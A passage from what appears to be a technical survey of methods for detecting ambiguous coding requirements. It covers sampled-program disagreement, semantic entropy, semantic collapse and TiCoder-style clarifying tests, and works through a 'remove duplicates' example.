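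All four benchmarks tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so there is no comparable figure for how often a 2026 model asks about a single function. Newer models still encounter incomplete specifications. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents on repositories, rewrote 294 specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol had both failed and whose hidden tests appeared to require behaviour that the text left out. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved 75, and software failures cut short the checks on the other 219.

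## Detecting ambiguity by comparing sampled programs

When a requirement is ambiguous, a model may write code for one reading without mentioning the others, then follow a different reading when it runs again. A tool can therefore look for ambiguity by sampling several programs for the same requirement, running them on the same inputs and checking whether their outputs differ. This method needs no reference solution, and the model does not have to judge whether the text is ambiguous. The models that Yang and colleagues asked to make that judgment did little better than chance.

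### The consistency check in ClarifyGPT

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, built this comparison into a system that asks the user questions only when the sampled programs disagree. The check has five steps:

1. **Seed inputs.** A prompt shows a language model the requirement, along with a few other requirements and good test inputs for them, and asks for difficult inputs and corner cases.
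2. **Type-aware mutation.** Ordinary code picks an input at random and makes one small change that suits its type. A number goes up or down by 1, a string loses or repeats a piece, and a list loses an item, repeats one or gets an altered one. The new input joins the pool, and the loop continues until the pool is large enough.
3. **Sampling.** The model writes n programs for the requirement at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature is the setting that controls randomness, and near zero the model almost always picks the likeliest next fragment.
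4. **Execution.** Every program runs on every input.
5. **Decision.** If all the programs return the same outputs, ClarifyGPT treats the requirement as clear and returns one of them. If not, it treats the requirement as ambiguous, groups the programs by their outputs, and passes one program from each group to the step that writes the questions.

Mu and colleagues leave n unstated, but Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, give it as 25.

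Mutation is used because asking a model for hundreds of inputs is slow and expensive. It can also make an input better at separating readings. In the worked example, the seed [1, 2, 2] separates reading A (drop every repeated value) from the other two, but B (keep the first copy) and C (keep the last) both return [1, 2]. Lowering the last item by 1 gives [1, 2, 1], which separates all three.

Mutation can also produce invalid inputs. For the requirement that asks for the product of the digits of a positive integer, subtracting 1 from the seed 1 gives 0, which is invalid. Given 0, a program that strips off digits until nothing remains returns 1, and a program that reads the digits from the written number returns 0. The check would flag the requirement as ambiguous even though both programs are correct on every valid input.

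With GPT-4, the check flagged 140 of the 427 problems in MBPP-sanitized, a hand-verified set of short Python tasks. It isn't clear how many of those 140 are ambiguous, because Mu and colleagues never compared the flags with human judgements. GPT-4 on its own failed about 29% (124) of all 427 problems, so most of the flagged problems could just be ones it found hard. The reported gains in pass@1 don't rule this out, because an answer from somebody who has seen the tests can help with a hard problem as well as an ambiguous one.

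The check also requires that a tool can generate the program's inputs and compare its outputs. Mu and colleagues consider it unsuitable for programs that take images or files, and of limited use for programs that return nothing.

### Semantic clusters and semantic entropy

A semantic cluster is a group of candidate programs that return the same outputs on all the inputs tried. ClarifyGPT only checks whether there is more than one cluster, so a split of nine programs to one counts the same as an even split. Semantic entropy also takes the sizes of the clusters into account. If cluster s holds a share p(s) of the programs, the entropy in bits is

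H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where the sum runs over all clusters. It is zero when every program behaves alike, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ of the number of programs, when no two do.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for the "remove duplicate occurrences" requirement. Three follow reading A, five follow reading B and two follow reading C.

| Input | Outputs | Cluster sizes | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
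| [1, 2, 1] | [2]; [1, 2]; [2, 1] | 3, 5, 2 | 1.49 |
| [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5] | [1, 3, 5]; [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | 3, 7 | 0.88 |
| [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | 10 | 0 |

The programs are the same in every row. Someone who tried only [1, 2, 3] would conclude that the requirement was clear, while trying only the longer list would reveal two readings and miss the third. Running all three inputs gives 1.49 bits. Programs must match on every input to share a cluster, so extra inputs can split clusters but never merge them.

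Random inputs are a poor way to find a list that separates B from C. If a tool draws lists of three integers between 1 and 100, only about 3% contain a repeated value, and only about 1% have the necessary form [x, y, x]. Ten random lists would miss the difference about nine times in ten. A model with the word "duplicate" in its prompt will presumably suggest lists with duplicates, so there is good reason to start from its seeds.

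The number of sampled programs also matters. If the model follows reading C 20% of the time, a sample of five programs will miss C about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and then no input can reveal it.

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, tried to avoid depending on particular inputs. They adapted semantic entropy from work on ordinary text and clustered programs using symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of concrete values and records the condition for taking each path. A tool then searches for any input on which two programs would differ. The search needs a time limit because no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent. They put two programs in the same cluster if the tool found no difference within ten seconds.

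Sharma and David tested whether uncertainty predicts failure on contest problems with clear wording. With five programs per problem from an older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the correlation between uncertainty and the share of tests passed was −0.51 on easy problems when every program had equal weight. The probability that the model assigned to its program was nearly useless as a predictor, with a correlation of 0.17. However, the printed formula for uncertainty omits the weight p(s) in front of the logarithm, and the paper's worked example uses this version. It gives an uncertainty of 7.4 for a case in which one cluster holds 99.95% of the probability, although the true entropy is below 0.01 bits. If the experiments used the same formula, the correlations with uncertainty largely reflect the number of clusters.

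### Incoherence as a measure of error

Entropy has no fixed relation to how often the programs are wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, proposed a measure that does. Draw two programs P and Q independently from the model, and draw an input X from a distribution that represents normal use. The incoherence I is the probability that the programs disagree, and the error E is the probability that one program disagrees with the correct function f:

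I = Pr[P(X) ≠ Q(X)], E = Pr[P(X) ≠ f(X)].

The probability I that two sampled programs return different outputs for an input is at most 2E, where E is the probability that a sampled program is wrong on an input. If the outputs differ, at least one of the programs is wrong. Each is wrong with probability E, so the probability that at least one is wrong cannot exceed 2E.

For the pool of ten programs, assume that the three lists in the table are equally likely inputs. On [1, 2, 1], two randomly drawn programs differ with probability 1 − (0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.62. On the longer list the figure is 0.42, and on [1, 2, 3] it is zero, so the incoherence is about 0.35. The error depends on what the user wanted. It is 0.47 for a user who wanted A, 0.27 for B and 0.37 for C. The theorem guarantees only that it is at least 0.17, half the incoherence. (The incoherence itself is not a lower bound, since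 0.35 is more than 0.27.)

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, with ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs made by mutation. Among tasks with any observed error, the programs disagreed on an average of 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval across the models. Where the programs all agreed, the mean error was lower but far from zero, at 19% on MBPP compared with 30% overall.

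Sampling more programs improved detection more than adding test inputs did. With GPT-4o on MBPP, the detection rate was 40% with two programs, 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised it only from 68% to 74%. Increasing the temperature from 0.2 to 1 raised it from 54% to 81% with almost no extra overhead. However, all these runs started from the benchmark's own test inputs, so the small gain from extra inputs may not hold for a tool that has to create its own seed inputs.

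Valentin and colleagues say that the method never produces false positives, which follows from the assumption that each task has exactly one correct function. But a user who plans to sort the list and would accept either B or C gets a false positive, because the programs disagree even though both are fine. For a user with one reading in mind, incoherence does show that some programs are unsuitable.

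### Distance-aware uncertainty

Two programs that differ on one input in ten end up in separate clusters, just like two that differ on all ten. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, argue that the second case should count for more. They define the distance d(i, j) between clusters i and j as the average difference between their outcomes over all the inputs. An input contributes 0 if the outputs are equal and 1 if they differ. Crashes get values in between: by default 1 if only one program crashes, 0.8 if both crash with different errors and 0.6 if both crash with the same error. Semantic Distance Entropy (SDE) then weights each pair of clusters by their sizes:

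SDE = Σ p(i) p(j) d(i, j), over all pairs of clusters i < j.

In the worked example, A differs from B and from C on two of the three lists, and B differs from C on one. The result is 0.3 × 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.17.

When no program crashes, SDE is always half the incoherence on the same inputs, because both count how often a random pair of programs disagrees. The "distance" counts the inputs on which two programs' outputs differ and ignores how different those outputs are, so returning [2, 1] instead of [1, 2] counts as much as returning an empty list.

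A variant, DSDE, compares the other programs only with the first one, the one a user would normally see. If that program follows B, DSDE is 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.27, which is the same as the error calculated above for a user who wanted B. Crashes aside, DSDE is the error you would measure if you assumed the first program was correct.

He and colleagues report large gains over earlier methods. They score each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed task gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen solved one, where 0.5 is chance. On LiveCodeBench with four models, DSDE scored between 0.81 and 0.84 and SDE between 0.79 and 0.83, while Valentin and colleagues' method scored between 0.53 and 0.69. The distance measure can't explain that gap, because halving every score doesn't change the ranking of the tasks. The gap must come from the treatment of crashes,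 the choice of inputs or the way He and colleagues ran the older method. They describe that method as comparing programs with the top one, but its definition compares random pairs. Another rival method's scores for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini are identical to three decimals, which looks like a copying error.

The practical finding is probably sounder. With GPT-4o-mini, three programs and three inputs gave an AUROC of 0.78, about 93% of the value with ten of each. Samples this small are enough to detect that a model is struggling with a hard problem, but they can easily miss a reading that the model follows one time in five, as the arithmetic above shows.

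He and colleagues also tried BigCodeBench, where one requirement often allows a range of outputs. Comparing outputs exactly puts valid programs in different groups, so they grouped programs by which conditions in the specification each one satisfied. The AUROC fell to 0.67. Grouping by conditions would also suit requirements that deliberately leave the output open, if somebody can state the conditions.

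### Disagreement without ambiguity

Mu and colleagues interpret disagreement among sampled programs as a sign that the requirement is unclear, while the three later groups, who tested it on tasks they considered clear, interpret it as a sign that the model is wrong. Both interpretations can be right, but measuring disagreement doesn't distinguish between them.

On contest problems, difficulty alone can cause much of the disagreement between sampled programs. Richter and Papadakis ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a version of LiveCodeBench with details removed or made vague, and its programs disagreed on half the tasks. These changes lowered its pass@1 by only 2.3 points, to 28.5%. Since the model fails about 70% of the problems with either wording, its programs probably disagreed mostly because the problems were too hard for it. ClarifyGPT would have asked the user questions about every task on which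 they disagreed.

One published way to separate the two causes is to include the model's earlier answer in the prompt and ask again. If a question has several valid answers, including one of them should barely change the probabilities of the others. If the model lacks the knowledge to answer, its output tends to follow whatever answer the prompt contains. Sharma and David adapted this idea to code, measured the dependence between successive answers, and found that it correlated only weakly with correctness (−0.22 on easy problems). Their problems were unambiguous, so they left testing whether the method detects ambiguity to future work.

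### Semantic collapse

The opposite failure, missing a real ambiguity, is harder to notice. If all ten sampled programs follow reading B, the entropy is zero on every possible input and the check classifies the requirement as clear. Richter and Papadakis use the term semantic collapse for cases where a requirement has several feasible interpretations but all the sampled programs follow one. The collapse is benign if that interpretation is the intended one and detrimental if it isn't, but comparing the programs can't distinguish the two cases.

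The procedure for measuring collapse samples one program at a time from the model. It runs each program after the first on the test inputs and compares the outputs with the first program's. If any output differs, the procedure stops and records that the model did not collapse. If k programs in a row match, it records a collapse. Stopping at the first difference saves money because only collapsed tasks use the whole budget.

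The data came from three benchmarks. Each of the 378 MBPP+ tasks had an ambiguous, an incomplete and a contradictory rewrite. The 164 HumanEval+ tasks and 182 recent LiveCodeBench problems each had one underspecified version, taken from Akli and colleagues. Richter and Papadakis sampled programs from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 0.8, usually with k = 10. They compared the programs on the benchmarks' own test inputs, and varied sessions and access keys in case a provider was returning stored replies.

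On the rewritten MBPP+ tasks, between 50% and 73% collapsed, depending on the model and the type of rewrite. Combining the reported rates for GPT-4.1-mini gives a full breakdown, in percent of tasks:

| Rewritten tasks | Programs disagree | All agree, intended program | All agree, another program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 49.7 | 27.3 | 23.0 |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 43.9 | 23.8 | 32.3 |
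| MBPP+, contradictory | 42.9 | 7.4 | 49.7 |
| HumanEval+, underspecified | 23.8 | 65.2 | 11.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 46.7 | 21.4 | 31.9 |

Comparing sampled programs detects the ambiguity in about half of the ambiguous MBPP+ tasks, and nearly a quarter of users get a program that fails the original tests with no warning. On the HumanEval+ tasks, the sampled programs all behave the same way more often, but they mostly match the intended program, probably because the task descriptions still contain sample inputs and outputs.

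Across all three models, detrimental collapse affected 23% to 55% of the rewritten MBPP+ tasks and 10% to 16% of the original ones, which are supposed to be clear. One original task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number, whether or not it was an integer, but the tests expected the largest integer.

Richter and Papadakis call a collapse "detrimental" whenever none of the programs passes the original tests, so the category includes more than shared default readings. On LiveCodeBench, the rate of detrimental collapse was between 18% and 32% with the original wording and no higher with the damaged wording, so those cases are presumably shared mistakes on hard problems. With the contradictory rewrites, a model that sensibly follows one of the two conflicting statements can fail because the tests are based on the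 other. The increase from the original to the ambiguous MBPP+ tasks (11.1% to 23.0% for GPT-4.1-mini) better indicates how much ambiguity adds to the rate.

Some of the rates also change unexpectedly as k grows. With independent samples, each additional program should uncover fewer new disagreements than the one before. Qwen3-32B's collapse rate on HumanEval+ was 92.7% with five programs and 89.6% with ten, so it should have fallen by at most about nine more points with 25, but it fell to 42.7%. Something other than the number of programs seems to have changed between those runs. The other two models' rates on HumanEval+ had no such drop and stayed at 70% or above with 25 programs.

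In real use there are no benchmark inputs to compare the programs on, so Richter and Papadakis repeated the comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1,000 inputs generated by a model and by mutation, as in ClarifyGPT. Detrimental collapse rose slightly on most of the rewritten sets, by at most 14% of its previous value, and fell by about half on LiveCodeBench. The comparison therefore misses ambiguity mainly because the sampled programs usually all behave the same way, not because the inputs are poor.

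### Getting a collapsed model to disagree

#### More samples

The simplest reply is to keep sampling. If k programs agree, the probability that the next one behaves differently is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, when

k ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε).

If ten sampled programs all match, we can be 95% confident only that other behaviours make up less than about 26% of what the model writes. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 matching programs per task, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost $391 for the 378 MBPP+ tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or roughly a dollar per function. In their trials with GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP+ tasks, sampling 25 programs instead of ten lowered detrimental collapse from 11.1% to 8.5%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 lowered it from 15.1% to 10.3% at no extra cost, so it is the better first step. Neither change helps if the model follows the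 other reading only once in ten thousand tries.

#### Several models

Different models may have different defaults. If one always follows A and another always follows B, each has an entropy of zero, but a pool with equal numbers of programs from both has an entropy of 1 bit. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) show that the entropy of such a pool is the average entropy within the models plus a term for the disagreement between them. Here, disagreement accounts for the whole bit. They treat that term as a sign of gaps in the models' knowledge, but when a requirement is ambiguous, it can equally come from two models that are both proficient in the language and have different defaults.

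Wei and colleagues sampled six programs per problem from each of two small models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. When at least three of the six programs were wrong, five or more had the same wrong behaviour 31% of the time for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When they took three programs from each model instead, the figure was 6%.

Larger comparisons are less encouraging. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 contest problems and found that programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Majority voting among five programs achieved only 44% of the reliability gain that would be expected if failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 23 models in five agent systems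 and also found that failures were concentrated in a few recurring families of bugs.

These results weaken detection less than they weaken voting. Two programs that fail the same test with different wrong outputs can both mislead a vote, but they still fall into separate clusters, so the disagreement is detected. Only identical wrong outputs go undetected, and Wei and colleagues' 6% suggests that these are much rarer across models, at least for two weak ones.

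But none of the three experiments tested whether models interpret an ambiguous requirement the same way, because all used tasks with a single intended behaviour. Shared habits could well be stronger in how models interpret requirements. Nogueira and colleagues point to an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs written independently by human developers failed on the same inputs, partly because the developers had interpreted ambiguous specifications the same way. Models trained on much the same public code are likely to differ even less over which copy of a duplicate to keep. Adding a second model is still worth the modest cost, but agreement between the two is weak evidence that the requirement is clear.

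#### Diverse solutions and reworded requirements

A tool could also ask one model for several different solutions. Richter and Papadakis mention sampling for diversity only as future work, and the nearest evidence is indirect. Nogueira and colleagues found that reliability depended much less on the choice of prompting strategy than on the choice of models. A request for "different" programs may produce one that uses a loop, one that uses a set and one that uses a dictionary, all of which keep the first copy. Asking for different interpretations targets the ambiguity more directly, but the tool would then need another way to discard the implausible ones.

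Rewording the requirement before each sample might lead a model away from its default reading. Akli and colleagues found that altered wording can move a model off a wrong solution, but they measured correctness, not whether the rewordings brought out a second reading. The same sensitivity to wording would also cause false alarms on clear tasks.

#### Signals inside the model

Sampling programs can miss an interpretation that the model considers unlikely. At the point where the model writes code to keep the first copy, it might give the alternative a probability of 5%, and ten samples would miss it 60% of the time. The probabilities of the possible next fragments would show it in a single run. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) uses the entropy of these probabilities to measure uncertainty. For one model, Qwen3-14B, this matched the best competing method that needs repeated sampling, with less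 than a third of the computation. Combining it with checks on the programs' behaviour and on pseudo-code gave an average AUROC of 0.78 over five models, compared with 0.70 for the best earlier method.

That score again measures how well uncertainty predicts incorrect code. High entropy at one fragment may also reflect only a choice between two variable names, and many commercial models don't provide their probabilities. If a model assigns all its probability to keeping the first copy, the fragment that implements this choice will have no higher entropy than the rest of the code.

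## Tests as questions to the user

Once a tool has found an input on which two candidate programs differ, it can show that input to the user and ask about the output. In the worked example, it might ask whether f([1, 2, 1]) should return [1, 2]. If the user says yes, the tool can reject the programs that drop repeated values altogether (reading A) and those that keep the last copy (reading C), leaving the programs that keep the first copy (reading B). If the user says no, it can reject the B programs. The user doesn't need to read any code or to have noticed that "duplicate occurrences" was unclear. If the answer is yes, the user also gets a test to rerun whenever the code changes.

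### Distinguishing inputs before language models

The method comes from program synthesis, a field that builds programs automatically from specifications or examples. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) presents a way to build short, loop-free programs from a set of components, for tasks such as manipulating the bits of a number. It relies on an oracle, which is anything that can give the correct output for a chosen input. The oracle could be a person or, when the aim is to understand deliberately obscured malware, the malware itself, which an analyst can run but not easily read.

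The search goes as follows:

1. Find a program P that fits all the examples so far.
2. Look for another program Q that also fits them, together with an input x on which P and Q return different outputs.
3. If there is no such pair, stop, because every program that still fits behaves like P.
4. Otherwise, ask the oracle for the correct output on x, add it to the examples and go back to step 1.

The search uses an SMT solver, software that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. Lecture slides from Purdue University describe the unknowns in the formula as the connections between components. With a fixed set of components and no loops, a program is a choice of which component feeds which, so the question in step 2 fits into one finite formula. If the solver proves that no distinguishing input exists, no ambiguity remains among programs made from those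 components.

*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) applies a similar idea for people who don't program. Its system, FlashProg, extracts data from documents. The user highlights a few examples, such as two author names in a bibliography, and FlashProg builds programs that would extract the rest. As many as 10³⁰ programs can fit the examples. FlashProg runs the top-ranked program and some close alternatives on the document, finds the first place where they select different text, such as "D. Richards" and "C. D. Richards", and asks the user which selection, if either, is right. Each answer becomes a new example, and no field in the user study needed more than five rounds.

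FlashProg looks for distinguishing inputs in the user's own data, so it needs no solver to find them. This is fast, and every question concerns text that the user wants to process. However, someone who requests a function rarely has a list of all the inputs it will receive. FlashProg also considers only the ten best-ranked alternatives for each part of a program, so the options can leave out the intended one. The user then has to highlight another example.

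Neither approach carries over directly to general Python, where a function can loop an unknown number of times, call itself, accept values of almost any type and use libraries written in other languages. In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) point out that mainstream languages have no reasoning engine that can solve for inputs that distinguish programs. They therefore had a language model guess useful tests, and ran them to see which ones distinguished the programs. A tool can still search for such inputs symbolically, as Sharma and David's does for ten seconds, but the programs may differ even if it finds none.

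### How TiCoder chooses a question

Their system is called TiCoder, and the 2022 version works like this:

1. The model writes 100 programs and 50 tests. To get a test, TiCoder gives the model the function's description and header with an empty body, followed by the start of a test for it to complete.
2. TiCoder cuts each test off after its first assertion (the line that compares an output with the expected one). It then makes more tests by replacing the expected output with whatever each candidate program returns for that input.
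3. It runs every test on every program.
4. It ranks the tests by how evenly they split the programs, and shows the top one to the user.
5. It removes the programs that conflict with the user's answer, ranks the rest by how many of the generated tests they pass, and returns to step 4.

The loop ends when the tests run out or TiCoder reaches its question limit. The user then gets the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs.

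Replacing the expected outputs makes it possible to use good inputs from bad tests. Suppose the model writes the test f([1, 2, 1]) == [1, 2, 1]. All ten programs in the example pool (three for A, five for B and two for C) fail it, so it doesn't separate them. But its input is the best one available. Running the programs on that input produces [2], [1, 2] and [2, 1], and each output gives a new test. When Lahiri and colleagues switched this step off, the score after five questions fell by about four points on both of their benchmarks.

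To rank a test t, let G⁺ be the set of programs that pass it and G⁻ the set of programs that return a different output. The score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger:

s(t) = min(|G⁺|, |G⁻|) / max(|G⁺|, |G⁻|),

or 0 if both groups are empty. Programs that crash belong to neither group. For the pool of ten, the scores are:

| Test | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
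| f([1, 2, 1]) == [1, 2] | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| f([1, 2, 1]) == [2] | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| f([1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5]) == [1, 3, 5] | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| f([1, 2, 1]) == [2, 1] | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| f([1, 2, 3]) == [1, 2, 3] | 10 | 0 | 0 |

TiCoder would ask about f([1, 2, 1]) == [1, 2] first, because either answer eliminates half of the programs. If the user says yes, only the five B programs remain. If the answer is no, three A programs and two C programs remain. Any test that separates them now scores 2/3, and the user's answer to it leaves a single reading.

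The score counts programs and doesn't measure what a user might plausibly want. If the model had written nine programs for B and one for A, the best available test would score only 1/9, even if half of all users wanted A. If all ten programs follow B, which is the semantic collapse that Richter and Papadakis measured, every test scores 0 and TiCoder has no basis for choosing one.

### Pass or fail, or the right output

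In the 2022 version, the user can only accept or reject the proposed output. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) compares this with a second format, in which a user who rejects an output also supplies the right one. A rejection alone removes only the programs that return the rejected output, while a supplied output removes every program that returns anything else. If the user wants reading C and is asked whether f([1, 2, 1]) == [1, 2], the first format leaves A and C, and the second leaves only C. If the pool contains only two behaviours on an input, the formats are equivalent, since rejecting one leaves the other.

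The difference matters more when no program does what the user wants. A fourth reading of "remove duplicate occurrences" would remove only consecutive repeats, as the Unix command `uniq` does with the lines of a file, so [1, 2, 1] would stay unchanged. A user who wants this rejects [1, 2] and then [2], which leaves only the two C programs, and they are also wrong. The test f([1, 2, 1]) == [2, 1] would reveal this, but it scores 0 because both programs pass it, the same score as a useless test on [1, 2, 3]. A tool that stops as soon as the remaining programs agree would return a behaviour that the user never approved. It should ask for confirmation at least once, even if every test scores 0. In the second format, the user would type [1, 2, 1] at the first question and eliminate all ten programs, which would at least show that none of them is suitable.

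Fakhoury and colleagues use the same score in both formats, but it isn't well suited to the second, where the user supplies the output and only the test's input matters. In the table, f([1, 2, 1]) == [2] and the test on the longer list tie at 0.43, even though an output for [1, 2, 1] identifies one of three readings and an output for the longer list can't separate B from C. The score would need to account for all the groups an input produces, as semantic entropy does.

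Supplying outputs is also more work than accepting or rejecting a test, and sometimes it is unreasonable to ask, as in Fakhoury and colleagues' example of the 100th prime number. Even on short tasks, the programmers in their study made more mistakes when they had to supply outputs for edge cases. Accepting or rejecting also extends more easily to tests that check a condition, such as that a stack returns the element most recently put on it. For a function that returns True or False, neither format has an advantage.

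### Inputs that have no right answer

A generated test can use an input that the function was never meant to handle, such as −4 for a function that computes real square roots. TiCoder therefore allows a third answer, "undefined", and removes no programs when the user gives it, because any behaviour is acceptable on an invalid input. Lahiri and colleagues also intend this answer for tests that contain a syntax error or whose result depends on when they run, such as one that asserts that today is Sunday.

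These questions waste the user's time, and the ranking can favour them. One MBPP function, `zero_count`, divides by the length of a list, so the reference solution crashes on an empty list. In an example from Fakhoury and colleagues, 8 of 80 distinct programs passed the test `zero_count([]) == 0`, 11 returned something else and 61 crashed. The score ignores crashes, so the test scored 8/11, or 0.73, the highest of any test. The simulated user answered "undefined", and all 80 programs stayed in the pool. Dividing the smaller group by the whole pool would have given 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an even split, and the test would have ranked much lower.

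It is less clear that "undefined" was the right answer. The simulated user gives that answer whenever the reference solution crashes, but a real user may want an empty list to produce 0 or a clear error message. Fang and colleagues list edge cases like this among the details programmers need to ask about. Some questions counted as wasted in the simulation could therefore have settled a real ambiguity.

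Requirements that deliberately allow more than one output cause another problem. Suppose a function may return any one of the most frequent values in a list. A user who accepts f([1, 1, 2, 2]) == 1 removes every correct program that returns 2, and the approved test will keep rejecting correct programs later. Rejecting the output is no better, because 1 is also correct. TiCoder has no answer that means "this output is fine, and so are others", so "undefined" does the least damage, even though the input is valid.

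### Results with a simulated user

Both TiCoder papers used the benchmarks' reference solutions to answer the questions. They tested on MBPP-sanitized and on HumanEval with the sample inputs and outputs removed from its descriptions. The results are from 2022 to 2024, and all the models are now old.

Lahiri and colleagues raised the pass@1 of Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, from 48.24% to 70.73% on MBPP with one question and to about 86% with five. On HumanEval, pass@1 rose from 30.49% to 55.28% with one question and to about 84% with five. The choice of test made a large difference. With randomly chosen tests, five questions gave 71.89% on MBPP and 57.76% on HumanEval, only slightly more than one well-chosen question gave.

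The first test that TiCoder proposed matched the intended behaviour on 61.12% of MBPP tasks and 73.17% of HumanEval tasks. Within ten questions, it had proposed at least one matching test on 87.12% and 95.73% of tasks, respectively. A match is useful because the user can keep the test, but it doesn't measure how good the question was. For example, the test `f([1, 2, 3]) == [1, 2, 3]` matches the intent under all three readings, so it can't help distinguish between them.

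Fakhoury and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven models. The table gives pass@1 in percent for three of them. The last column gives the share of tasks with at least one correct program among the 100 sampled.

| Model and benchmark | No questions | Pass/fail, 1 question | Pass/fail, 5 | Output, 1 question | Output, 5 | Any of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, MBPP | 48.25 | 68.42 | 81.97 | 76.97 | 87.71 | 89.75 |
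| Codex, HumanEval | 30.49 | 51.66 | 74.37 | 57.25 | 84.50 | 91.49 |
| CodeGen-6B, MBPP | 14.85 | 28.62 | 53.67 | 39.64 | 66.56 | 69.55 |
| CodeGen-6B, HumanEval | 11.41 | 15.32 | 29.56 | 26.34 | 48.12 | 43.55 |
| GPT-4-32k, MBPP | 67.13 | 81.56 | 83.70 | 84.78 | 85.79 | 87.35 |
| GPT-4-32k, HumanEval | 60.72 | 76.10 | 79.49 | 81.37 | 82.54 | 89.02 |

Fakhoury and colleagues report an average gain of about 46 points within five questions (45.97 in the abstract and 45.73 in the text). Their detailed results give lower averages over all seven models and both benchmarks, about 33.5 points when the simulated user supplies outputs and about 26 when it only accepts or rejects them. The paper refers in several places to four tested models, so the reported figure may come from an earlier version. The four non-chat models average about 44 points, which is closer to that figure.

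They also write that the pass/fail format always stays within 9% of the other format. That holds for the three chat models, where the gap after five questions is about three points at most, but the gap for CodeGen-6B on HumanEval is more than 18 points. CodeGen-6B's final score of 48.12% is suspect in any case, because TiCoder only selects from programs that the model has already written and so can't exceed the 43.55% in the last column.

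The strongest models gained the least, and nearly all of their gain came from the first question. GPT-4-32k rose from 67.13% to 84.78% on MBPP with one supplied output, and four more outputs added only one percentage point. By then it was close to the highest score possible with the programs it had generated.

As with ClarifyGPT, these gains don't measure how much ambiguity the questions resolved, because the reference solution's answers also expose ordinary bugs. The gains also look larger because the baseline is the average quality of programs sampled at a high temperature. With the temperature at zero and no questions, Codex scored 61.59% on MBPP in the 2022 experiment, which is more than half of the way from the 48.24% baseline to the score after one question.

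### Choosing by agreement, without the user

A tool can also generate the same programs and tests, run every program on every test, and choose a program without asking the user. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, then returns any program from the highest-scoring group.

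Suppose the model writes four tests for the worked example: the two from the table above, on [1, 2, 3] and on [1, 2, 1] with output [1, 2], another on [1, 2, 1] with output [2], and one that expects the longer list to become [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The A programs pass two tests and score 3 × 2 = 6. The B programs pass three and score 5 × 3 = 15. The C programs pass two and score 2 × 2 = 4, so CodeT returns a B program. A user who wanted A gets the wrong program and never learns there was a choice, even though the model wrote a test that would have revealed it.

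Chen and colleagues assume that the model produces programs and tests independently of each other, and that incorrect programs rarely agree by chance. Both assumptions are reasonable approximations when errors are random, but both fail when a requirement is ambiguous. Programs that follow an unintended reading agree because they implement the same reading, and a model that tends to keep first copies in its code will probably write tests that require them too. Agreement then measures how often the model produces a given reading.

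CodeT works well on ordinary benchmarks, where the usual reading of a requirement is normally the correct one. It raised Codex's pass@1 from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval and from 58.1% to 67.7% on MBPP. Lahiri and colleagues ran their own version of CodeT on the programs they used for TiCoder, which allows a fairer comparison than the published scores. It reached 63.70% on MBPP and 58.54% on HumanEval. With one question to a perfect user, TiCoder scored 7 points higher than CodeT on MBPP and 3 points lower on HumanEval, although a different configuration scored about one point higher than CodeT on HumanEval. With five questions, TiCoder's lead was 22 points on MBPP and 26 on HumanEval. These differences are a better estimate of what the user contributes than TiCoder's gain over a randomly chosen program.

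Researchers still use CodeT as a baseline and reuse its parts, though it takes a lot of compute. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) allows it up to 500 generated tests per problem on HumanEval+, but only 100 on LiveCodeBench, where longer problems make each test take more compute to generate. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies CodeT's agreement check to the tests and discards those it classifies as invalid. This makes sense for building a test suite, but it could make good questions harder to find, because a test passed only by programs that follow one reading of the requirements may look invalid when it is evidence of a second reading.

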